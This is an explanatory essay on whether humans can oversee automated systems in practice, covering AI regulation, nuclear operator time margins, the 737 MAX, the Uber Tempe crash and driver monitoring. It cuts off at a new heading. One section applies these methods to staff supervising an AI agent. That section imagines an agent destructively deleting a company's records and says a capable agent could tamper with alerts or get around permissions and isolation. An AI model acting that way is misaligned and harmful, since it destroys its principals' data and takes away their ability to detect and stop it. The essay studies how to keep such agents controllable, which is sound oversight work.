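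Writers don't use the two terms consistently. Gaube and colleagues count halting a system in real time as oversight. Manheim and Homewood note that the same quality inspector on a production line can be described as part of the system or as someone overseeing it from outside. They think managers should choose one description and document it, along with what the supervision is meant to achieve. They also warn that a person whose job is to approve decisions the computer has already made provides only "a veneer of human oversight". An agency could have such a person on its organization chart and use either term for the arrangement.

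### What the rules require

Article 14 of the AI Act resembles the research definitions most closely. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things: understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it; remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing the evidence against it); interpret the output correctly; disregard or reverse it; and stop the system safely.

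Sterz and colleagues compared an almost final version of this list with their own conditions. The powers to override and stop the system match causal power and self-control, and the requirements about understanding match epistemic access. Nothing directly matches fitting intentions, so a manager's savings target could undermine a system that satisfies the article. The list also doesn't mention the system's input, although the cleaner's problem comes entirely from a misleading wage record. And an overseer can be aware of automation bias but still not resist it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that it may help to show overseers the machine's output only after they have formed their own view of the case.

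The word "enabled" means that the article concerns what a system allows people to do. It doesn't specify how many files an officer may have to review in a day or what share of wrong flags she must catch. A separate article requires the organizations that use these systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and it sets no numbers either. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail but are behind schedule.

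When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. This doesn't guarantee two real checks, because each person may rely on the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk of "diffusion of responsibility" when they worked through a hiring case with two designated overseers. National or EU lawmakers can also waive the two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

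None of this is binding yet. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agency whose software is running before 2 December 2027 has until 2 August 2030 to comply, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

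Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent and for laws that include safeguards. If a glance from an official were enough to mean that a decision was not "solely" automated, agencies could easily avoid the article. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines from 2018, which call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

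The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a computer-generated credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the flag on the cleaner's file might be the decision, whoever signs the form afterwards. The court didn't set a threshold for "strongly", but an agency could roughly estimate how much its officers rely on the flags by counting how often they depart from them.

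In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, but the Act sets no minimum amount of time, information or authority for the human. An agency could believe in good faith that its officer is meaningfully involved, while the cleaner's lawyer agrees on the facts but believes the opposite.

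Military rules are equally flexible. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has explained that the appropriate level varies with the situation and that judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where and when to use a weapon that then selects its own targets.

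Experts disagree about whether this is enough. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Peter Asaro and others think an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while Mark Roorda thinks careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures can be enough. The directive also requires realistic testing and, for some weapons, a review by senior officials before the military develops or fields them. Testers can measure how often a weapon hits the wrong target, but they have no agreed scale for how much judgment its commander exercised.

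### Policies that nobody tested

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies from around the world and found that they relied on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence he collected suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. He also thinks the policies can make things worse, because the promise of a human reviewer makes it easier for a government to justify using a flawed algorithm.

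Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did catch a machine's errors, so it would be too strong to say that people can't oversee algorithms. But Green's main recommendation doesn't depend on that claim. He wants agencies to produce evidence that people can do a particular oversight job before anyone relies on them to do it. If the officers at the benefits agency are good at spotting wrong flags, the agency should be able to show this fairly easily. Policymakers don't seem to have taken the advice. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

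In Poland, for example, an override existed mainly on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, the country's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, according to GISWatch, which reports on digital rights. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored every answer from 0 to 8. The total determined the person's profile, which in turn determined what help they could get. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that 2 percent of the unemployed fell into the first profile, 65 percent into the second and 33 percent into the third. When asked what mainly kept them from returning to work, people had to choose from 22 fixed answers.

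Clerks could in theory change a profile, but according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software recorded each change and the clerk was supposed to type in a justification. HIIG also found that the rules made it difficult to move a person to another category. The result was also hard to check, because the labour ministry refused to disclose the algorithm until a court ruled against it in 2016.

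Sterz and colleagues think that a duty to explain decisions can make overseers more attentive. They also point out that it can discourage overrides if the overseer has to file a report whenever she disagrees with the machine and fears that her explanation won't be good enough. A clerk who thinks a profile is probably wrong but can't prove it may accept it. An agency could reduce this problem by also requiring reasons for a random sample of the profiles that clerks accept.

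The Polish software recorded every change, so the ministry could calculate an override rate, the share of outputs that staff rejected or changed. A very low rate would have been a reason to investigate, though not proof of failure. To settle the question, the ministry could have asked experienced staff to profile a few hundred people without seeing the software's answers, then compared their profiles with the software's.

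### Blame without power

When a clerk's name is on a bad decision, people may blame her even if she could hardly have prevented it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

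An organization may find this arrangement attractive. The benefits agency pays one salary for a reviewer, and when newspapers report that the cleaner has lost his home, it can announce that it has retrained the officer who signed the decision. But the wage records will still be misleading and the screen still won't show the payment dates, so the next claimant whose employer pays late will have the same problem.

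Both philosophical accounts imply that such blame is misplaced. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she has causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control, so an officer who lacks any of these isn't responsible for failing to prevent it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would look for responsibility among the people the officer depends on. They discuss pilots who have to rely on automatic collision avoidance. A pilot ought to check beforehand whether the system will let him do his duty, but he also has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, that person may be responsible. They add that holding someone legally responsible without the relevant kind of control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

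Tracing could still produce a crumple zone if an organization treated it as a formality. A company might appoint a "head of AI accountability" who understands the system and accepts that everyone will blame her, but give her no authority to delay a product. The company could then claim to have met the condition. To rule this out, tracing has to lead to someone who had a real choice.

Overseers seem to notice when they have no real choice. In a drone-crash experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The result concerns how overseers see themselves, and a boss or a judge may see them differently. But it suggests that an employer can learn from asking its reviewers what they think they could have prevented. An auditor could also list everything the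 officer can be punished for and check whether she has the permission, information and time to prevent each item.

Governments are still adopting control conditions without listing what the human must be able to do. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported that month. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December. Neither government published a definition of these terms.

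In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower statement that at least specified the decision, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Military decisions", by contrast, could include anything from ordering spare parts to launching a missile. The human "involved" could be a general who approves the plan for a campaign or an officer who checks every target. It could also be a soldier whose task, in an example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

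## Showing that a person can act in time: nuclear plants and aircraft

An overseer can have the authority and information to stop a failing system and still be too slow. Nuclear regulators in the United States check for this before a plant relies on a person to act. They calculate the time margin, which is the time available before harm occurs minus the time a person needs to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it.

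### When operators took the place of fire walls

In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded in 1980 with rules for keeping such systems apart. If two such systems share a fire area, the plant can put a barrier between them that withstands fire for three hours. If it installs fire detectors and automatic sprinklers, it can instead use a one-hour barrier or leave more than 20 feet between the systems with nothing flammable in the gap.

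In the early 1990s the NRC learned that Thermo-Lag, a fire barrier material that many plants had installed, didn't last as long as the rules required. Some plants never replaced it and relied on their staff instead. For example, if a fire disabled a valve, an operator would walk over and turn it by hand. In 2002 the NRC told the industry that many of these arrangements were unapproved and broke the rules. An industry representative replied that the arrangements were widespread.

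The NRC (2005) then proposed a rule that would have accepted such actions if they met certain criteria. NIRS, which campaigns against nuclear power, objected, and pointed out that most of the more than 400 public comments on an earlier draft opposed letting operators substitute for physical fire protection. The NRC eventually dropped the rule because it wouldn't have saved much paperwork, but in 2007 it published the criteria in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a guide for its own reviewers. A plant that meets the criteria may still break the fire rules. The guide isn't binding, but it does mean that a plant can't simply assert that its operators will act in time.

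### From an assertion to a timeline

The guide distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if someone can complete it in the available time, and one success in three attempts is enough to show that. It is reliable if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate.

Suppose a fire in a cable room could make a cooling valve close. Unless someone reopens the valve by hand within 30 minutes of the first fire alarm, the loss of cooling will ruin a pump that the plant needs to shut down safely. The plant's timeline might look like this:

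| Step | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fire and confirm where it is | 5 | 5 |
| Diagnose which valve has closed | 8 | 13 |
| Travel to the valve | 4 | 17 |
| Open it and check that water is flowing | 6 | 23 |
| Time margin | 7 | 30 |

The plant first has to specify the action, which includes everything from reading the instruments and fetching a key to checking that the valve has opened. Engineers then calculate the 30 minutes from the physics of the plant. They should use the shortest plausible figure, because the fire may damage the equipment at the worst possible moment.

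The plant has to measure the 23 minutes by having at least one established crew, chosen at random, carry out the action as realistically as possible. An expert panel that advised the NRC in 2004 warned plants not to pick the most recently trained crew and let it prepare. The panel wanted operators to start from as far away as they might reasonably be, and to wear breathing apparatus during the exercise if they would need it in a fire. A member of the fire brigade can't also open the valve during the same fire. If smoke could seriously reduce visibility, the plant should generally not count on the action.

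The operators' instruments have to survive the fire too. The NRC warns that one fault can corrupt several readings at once, and that the false readings together may look normal.

Even a good exercise leaves out problems that can occur in a real fire, such as a stiff handwheel, firefighters' hoses blocking the corridor, or a frightened operator. The NRC asked the six experts how much extra time a plant should allow for such problems. In one example, a sequence of actions took 24 minutes in an exercise, and the experts' estimates for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. One of them thought closing a valve by hand, which had taken 4 minutes in the exercise, could take 14. They also discussed a real case in which staff had estimated that a complex job would take 30 minutes, but a fairly realistic demonstration took nearly 90.

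The panel concluded that the time available should be at least twice the time measured in the demonstration. The NRC published this advice as an illustration, not a requirement. The valve job takes 23 minutes in an exercise, so the panel's standard would call for 46 minutes. The valve plan fails that standard because it allows only 30 minutes, seven more than the exercise took.

One solution is to act before finishing the diagnosis. The NRC calls an action "reactive" if the crew must first work out what has gone wrong, and "preventive" if the crew acts as soon as it confirms a fire in a particular place. If the procedure sent an operator to secure the valve whenever the crew confirmed a fire in that cable room, the crew wouldn't need the 8 minutes of diagnosis first. The remaining 15 minutes are half of the 30 available, so the plan would meet the panel's standard. Operators would sometimes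 make the trip unnecessarily, and the procedure would still have to cover the case where the fire had closed the valve before they arrived.

### When the answer is no, and when it changes

For new reactors and modifications to old ones, reviewers use the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*. It calls for a company to list the human actions that matter most for safety, show how long each one takes, add a margin and justify its size. While a design is still on paper, the company can estimate times from interviews, mock-ups or expert judgment, but it has to guard against bias because operators can be optimistic about how fast they work.

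Sometimes a person shouldn't be given the job. The NRC advises that an action needed within seconds of a pump failing should probably be automatic, because an operator is unlikely to notice and respond so quickly. According to GlobalSpec, an American Nuclear Society standard sets requirements for deciding whether an operator may perform a safety action or whether the plant needs automatic protection or a new design.

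A successful demonstration can also go out of date, because a plant may move a ladder, install new displays or lose experienced staff. The NRC therefore expects the company to redo the analysis when a modification affects an important action, and to monitor how well people perform from the day the plant first loads fuel. The aim is to notice a decline before it makes the plant unsafe. Keeping the analysis current can take a lot of work. One plant's *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions* is a 98-page evaluation in its ninth revision, with photographs of the equipment operators would have to handle.

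### Putting a number on human error

A timeline describes one crew on one day, but some crews are slower than others. Analysts have a formula for turning this variation into a probability that a crew responds too late, which appears in Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*:

probability of responding too late = 1 − Φ[ln(T / T½) / σ]

T is the time left for noticing and deciding after subtracting the time the physical work takes. T½ is the median time crews need to notice and decide, and σ is the spread between crews. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point.

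In the valve case, travelling and acting take 10 of the 30 minutes available, so T is 20 minutes. If the crew in the exercise was typical, the median time to detect and diagnose the problem is 13 minutes. The table uses two invented values of σ. About two thirds of crews take between 11 and 16 minutes for this step if σ is 0.2, and between 9 and 19 minutes if it is 0.4.

| Time available | Chance of being too late, σ = 0.2 | Chance of being too late, σ = 0.4 |
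|---|---|---|
| 23 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 1.6% | 14% |
| 46 minutes | less than 0.001% | 0.5% |

If the plant had exactly 23 minutes, a typical crew could pass the exercise, but half of all crews would still be too late in a fire. If it had 30 minutes, the risk of being too late would be about nine times higher with the larger spread than with the smaller one. One exercise with one crew can't show which spread is right.

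A crew can fail by running out of time, misreading the situation or turning the wrong valve. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (2005), developed for the NRC, separates failures of diagnosis from failures of action. It starts with a base probability of 1 in 100 for a failed diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for a failed action. The analyst then multiplies these by factors for eight conditions, including the available time, stress, the complexity of the task and the operator's training. Boring and Blackman, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, call the method reliable and easy to use.

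Suppose high stress doubles the chance of a wrong diagnosis and poor training multiplies it by ten. The probability rises from 0.01 to 0.2. If the operator also has barely enough time, and that multiplies the risk by another ten, the answer is 2, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H has a correction for cases with three or more unfavourable conditions. If F is the product of the factors, the corrected probability is

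(base × F) / (base × (F − 1) + 1)

Here F is 200 and the result is about 0.67. The correction keeps the result below 1 but adds no evidence about how operators behave.

The usual objection to such numbers is that they are more precise than the evidence behind them. Groth (2009), in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, noted that the factors overlap in almost every method of this kind, but few methods account for the overlap. An operator who is short of time is probably stressed for that reason, so multiplying by both factors may count the same problem twice. Similarly, a search found no data that the NRC's panel on time margins could use directly, so the panel's factor of two rests on expert judgment.

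Defenders can reply that the evidence has improved. The NRC has since collected operating records, simulator results and laboratory experiments, some of them from outside the nuclear industry, though the collection still includes expert judgment. It used this evidence to build a newer method that assesses detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams separately. The NRC also paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to examine the technical basis for how this method combines its factors.

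The numbers are probably good enough for comparing two control rooms, since most of the same mistakes would affect both estimates. They are a much weaker basis for promising that a person will stop a disaster 99 times out of 100. The 2007 guide calls for a demonstration that people can act with time to spare, and doesn't require a calculated error probability. An organization with no good data on its own staff would do well to start with such a demonstration too.

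### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had to check a similar assumption when it designed the 737 MAX. The aircraft had an automatic trim system, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. It relied on one sensor at a time. False readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

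The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's safety assessment in its September 2019 recommendation report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize that the aircraft was pushing its own nose down and would respond correctly by pulling back on the control column, trimming the aircraft to relieve the force and, if necessary, using two switches to cut power to the automatic trim.

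Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the sensor failure that could set MCAS off. In the accidents, this failure also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews were already dealing with these warnings when MCAS first moved the tail, so they had to find among several problems the one that pilots in the simulator had faced on its own.

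The assumed response time was also short. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that federal guidance allowed pilots four seconds to respond to this kind of fault. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. One slow response doesn't show how quickly most pilots would respond, but it was a good reason to time more of them.

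False readings set off MCAS on three flights. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft cut the power to the trim and landed safely, with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but their aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back with the hand wheel. The NRC gives one success in three attempts as an example of an action that is feasible but not necessarily reliable.

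Boeing could have used most of the nuclear method. Its simulators could reproduce the alarms far more realistically than a nuclear plant can reproduce smoke. It could have chosen airline crews at random, simulated the sensor failure without warning them and recorded how long they took to respond. If many crews had needed more than a few seconds, Boeing would have had a reason to redesign MCAS before anyone flew with it.

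Boeing redesigned MCAS after the crashes. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared two sensors, moved the tail only once for each event and could no longer overpower a pilot pulling on the column. These changes made safety depend less on how fast the pilots reacted.

The NTSB had also recommended that the FAA have manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could cause, and that the FAA develop better methods for validating manufacturers' assumptions about pilots. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which told the FAA to require that safety assessments of significant design changes account for realistic pilot response times. A revised FAA rule on system safety assessments took effect in September 2024. It made the requirements more consistent across an aircraft's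 systems and addressed hidden failures, which nobody notices until something else breaks.

Congress was less firm about alerts. The 2020 law would have required modern crew-alerting systems on airliners certified after December 2022, but that month Congress exempted two new versions of the MAX in return for other safety improvements. A manufacturer can call a four-second response time "realistic" without evidence, so someone needs to time a representative group of pilots with all the alarms sounding.

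### Timing the people who supervise AI agents

The same timeline can apply to AI. Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its customer database, and one night the agent starts deleting records it should keep. In an exercise, the staff take 5 minutes to notice an alert and 8 to rule out a planned clean-up. They need another 4 to reach someone authorized to cut off the agent's access, and 6 to cut it off and check that the deletions have stopped. The total is 23 minutes, as in the valve case.

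If the agent deletes 1,000 records a second, the company will lose 1.38 million of them in 23 minutes. If it could tolerate losing only 60,000, the available time is one minute and the time margin is minus 22 minutes. Better training might save a few minutes, but it couldn't close the gap.

Unlike reactor designers, the company can often lengthen the available time with a small change to its software. If it limits the agent to 20 deletions a second, the staff have 50 minutes, more than twice what they need. It could also keep deleted records in a holding area for a week. Or it could copy the preventive actions of nuclear operators by telling staff to cut off the agent's access at the first alert and diagnose the problem afterwards. It might automate the cutoff, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading because prices are falling too fast.

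Other parts of the nuclear method apply almost directly. The company should test whoever is on shift, including at three in the morning. It should also set off the other alerts that the failure would cause at the same time, which Boeing didn't do. The person responsible for stopping the agent shouldn't also have to repair the database. Staff need logs that the agent can't alter, just as plant operators need instruments that the fire can't reach. Even then, an exercise can't show whether people would notice the alert after months without incident.

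A change of model should also count as a modification. The new agent may work faster, have wider permissions or fail in ways that set off different alerts. A company that replaces its model every three months would have to repeat the exercise each time.

The method works less well for failures that nobody has listed. Engineers at a nuclear plant can start from a fire in a known room, with known equipment, and calculate how long the equipment will last. An agent that can write code, send messages and spend money has far more ways to do harm, and physics can't be used to calculate how long each one takes. A general stop command helps, because it can work even if the staff don't understand what has gone wrong. But, like Wiener's factory owner, they still need some sign that they should use it.

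An agent may also interfere with the timeline. Fire destroys whatever is near it, whereas an agent can affect any system it can access, possibly including the one that sends the alerts. A plant can protect its instruments from fire with distance and concrete, but a company has to rely on permissions and isolated systems, which a more capable agent might get around. A successful exercise is therefore good evidence about the failures the company rehearsed, but weaker evidence about others.

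Speed is the other difficulty. At 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, an agent could do more than 38 hours of human work in the 23 minutes that the staff need. If next year's agent can do the same harm ten times faster, a window of 50 minutes shrinks to 5, but the staff still need 23. The company then has to slow the agent down, limit what it can reach or have a machine respond first.

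People are still needed when the first response is automated. The NRC expects operators to monitor automatic functions, detect when they fail and take over if necessary. The database company's staff would have to check that the automatic stop still works and decide when the agent can safely start again. If the stop fails during an incident, they will still need their 23 minutes to respond.

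## Checking that the person is still attentive and still skilled

Staff who stop an AI agent in time during an exercise may fail to stop it a year later. By then they will have watched the agent work properly on hundreds of ordinary days, and they may no longer do any of that work themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why both the uneventful watching and the lack of practice make an overseer worse.

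### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable, but they leave the operators whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These often include taking over when something goes wrong.

Taking over requires skill, and skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After months of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own corrections. He also has to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual.

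Someone who suddenly has to take over an automated plant is also short of information. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone taking over suddenly doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge thought it was impossible for people to monitor an automated system well. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

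Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training. But managers are likely to cut training when a system has gone two years without a serious error. Her paper is mostly argument, with only a few studies behind it, but researchers have since tested much of it.

### Why people miss rare errors

The research on attention began in 1943, when the British commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In Mackworth's two-hour watching task, the decline in attention was most marked after 30 minutes. Later researchers found that it could start within five minutes if the task was demanding enough, as *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* recounts.

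People also miss rare things even when they can look for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

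Experts working at their own jobs seem to have the same problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session and missed only 12 percent on average. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six.

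The two settings differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. For instance, the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. But one would expect them to try harder for real patients, which makes the result more worrying. The result also suggests that an employer shouldn't rely on an exam full of errors to certify its reviewers, since these radiologists would have scored 88 percent on such an exam but caught 70 percent at work.

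A more accurate AI system can let fewer errors through even if its reviewer misses a larger share of them. Suppose a reviewer misses 12 percent of errors when half of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and 30 percent when only 1 percent are wrong. In the first case 600 errors get through, and in the second only 30. But the reviewer now catches 70 percent of errors, so a promise that they catch 88 percent is no longer true. This matters a great deal if one of those 30 errors could be catastrophic.

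Researchers disagree about why the effect occurs. Earlier studies suggested that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become less willing to call something a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. People whose minds had wandered also took longer to decide that there was no target. So a reviewer may not be reading a file even if they spend two minutes on it, though one who spends only two seconds probably isn't.

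People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, and many of the obvious remedies have failed in the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Forcing people to wait before answering didn't remove the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall, but the effect remained. Having two people search each image worked in one study but not in another.

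### The test driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. According to the NTSB, the operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34 percent of her time in the car glancing at it.

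Uber had prepared its operators with some care. They trained for at least three weeks, partly on a closed course with motorized dummies as pedestrians. In autonomous mode they had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake. Uber banned phones, and a camera in each car pointed at the operator.

But managers rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, and they couldn't document how often they looked. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule and fired nine of them. Occasional checks that found this many violations probably missed others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash.

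A few months earlier, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in the car. That person used a laptop to monitor the car's path and label unusual events. A new tablet made labelling simple enough for the driver to do, and with one operator per car Uber could run more cars. Even if labelling was the second operator's main duty, few people would watch television at the wheel with a colleague beside them.

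The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" as a contributing factor. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they did charge the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, after previously allowing ten. It also kept the Volvo's built-in emergency braking on while the test software was driving. This last change may be the most valuable, because the brakes work even when nobody is paying attention.

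### Why California's count was a poor measure

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report "disengagements". A disengagement occurs when the software fails and hands over control, or when the test driver has to take over for safety. Journalists often used the counts to rank companies. For 2018, Waymo reported about one disengagement every 11,000 miles and Apple about one every mile.

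The count depends on the driver as well as the car. A driver who watches television and never touches the wheel produces no disengagements until the software fails or the car hits something. Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles, with these invented results:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes by the software | 20 | 40 |
| Mistakes the driver stops | 19 | 20 |
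| Unnecessary takeovers by cautious drivers | 30 | 0 |
| Reported disengagements | 49 | 20 |
| Dangerous mistakes nobody stops | 1 | 20 |

Company B appears to be more than twice as good, although its software makes twice as many dangerous mistakes and its drivers miss half of them. Companies also had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety, and they could lower their counts by testing on easy roads. The count might also have discouraged drivers from taking over when they were unsure. An override rate for AI reviewers has the same weakness.

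To interpret the number, someone has to find out what the drivers missed. A company could replay its recordings to look for hazards that got no response, and simulate what would have happened if the drivers hadn't taken over. It would need to check the drivers' attention separately.

### Cars that monitor their drivers

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that drive a car in its motorway lane while the person at the wheel does something else. It requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. If the signs are missing, the car gives a warning, and after 15 seconds at most it asks the driver to take over. The driver then normally has at least 10 seconds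 before the car starts to stop.

This control condition is unusually complete because it specifies what to measure, how often, and what happens if the driver fails the check. But blinking shows only that the driver is awake. Someone who looks up from a film after an hour may have no idea what the surrounding cars are doing, like Bainbridge's operator who has just walked into the control room.

Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot have to supervise it constantly. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Autopilot and concluded that in some circumstances its controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model equipped with Autopilot and changed the software. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla promised more prominent alerts, a simpler way to switch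 the steering feature on and off, and additional checks on the driver.

Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this remedy was adequate. It had counted 20 crashes of cars with the new software. In preliminary tests with the driver-facing camera obscured, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The regulator also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it, according to Axios' *U.S. safety regulators investigate Tesla's autopilot recall* (2024).

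Twenty crashes don't prove much, because some would happen with any system and the count doesn't show how far the cars had driven. The test with the obscured camera is more informative, since a driver can cover the lens to avoid monitoring. Making a safeguard optional is also a strange way to prevent misuse, because the drivers who most need it are probably the least likely to turn it on.

Monitoring has since become more common, but its quality varies. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, assessed the safeguards of 14 partly automated driving systems and rated one "acceptable", two "marginal" and eleven "poor". Since July 2026, every new car sold in the European Union has had to warn drivers who look away from the road for too long. Manufacturers can loosen monitoring with a software update. In December 2025 Elon Musk said a new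 version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although most US states ban texting at the wheel.

### When the overseer works in a control room

Robotaxis have nobody at the wheel, but people still help them remotely. When it is unclear whether a road is closed, for example, a Waymo car sends a query to a remote worker. The worker answers or suggests a path, and the car keeps driving itself. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

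This arrangement avoids part of the vigilance problem, because nobody has to watch a car that is driving normally. But it is only what Gaube and colleagues call handover. The car won't request help when it makes a mistake with high confidence.

It also relies on the cars not all needing help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road and worsened the traffic jams. The previous month's average response time wouldn't have revealed this weakness, though a simulated power cut might have. A company whose staff supervise hundreds of AI agents could have the same problem if one bad update makes all the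 agents need help within a few minutes.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

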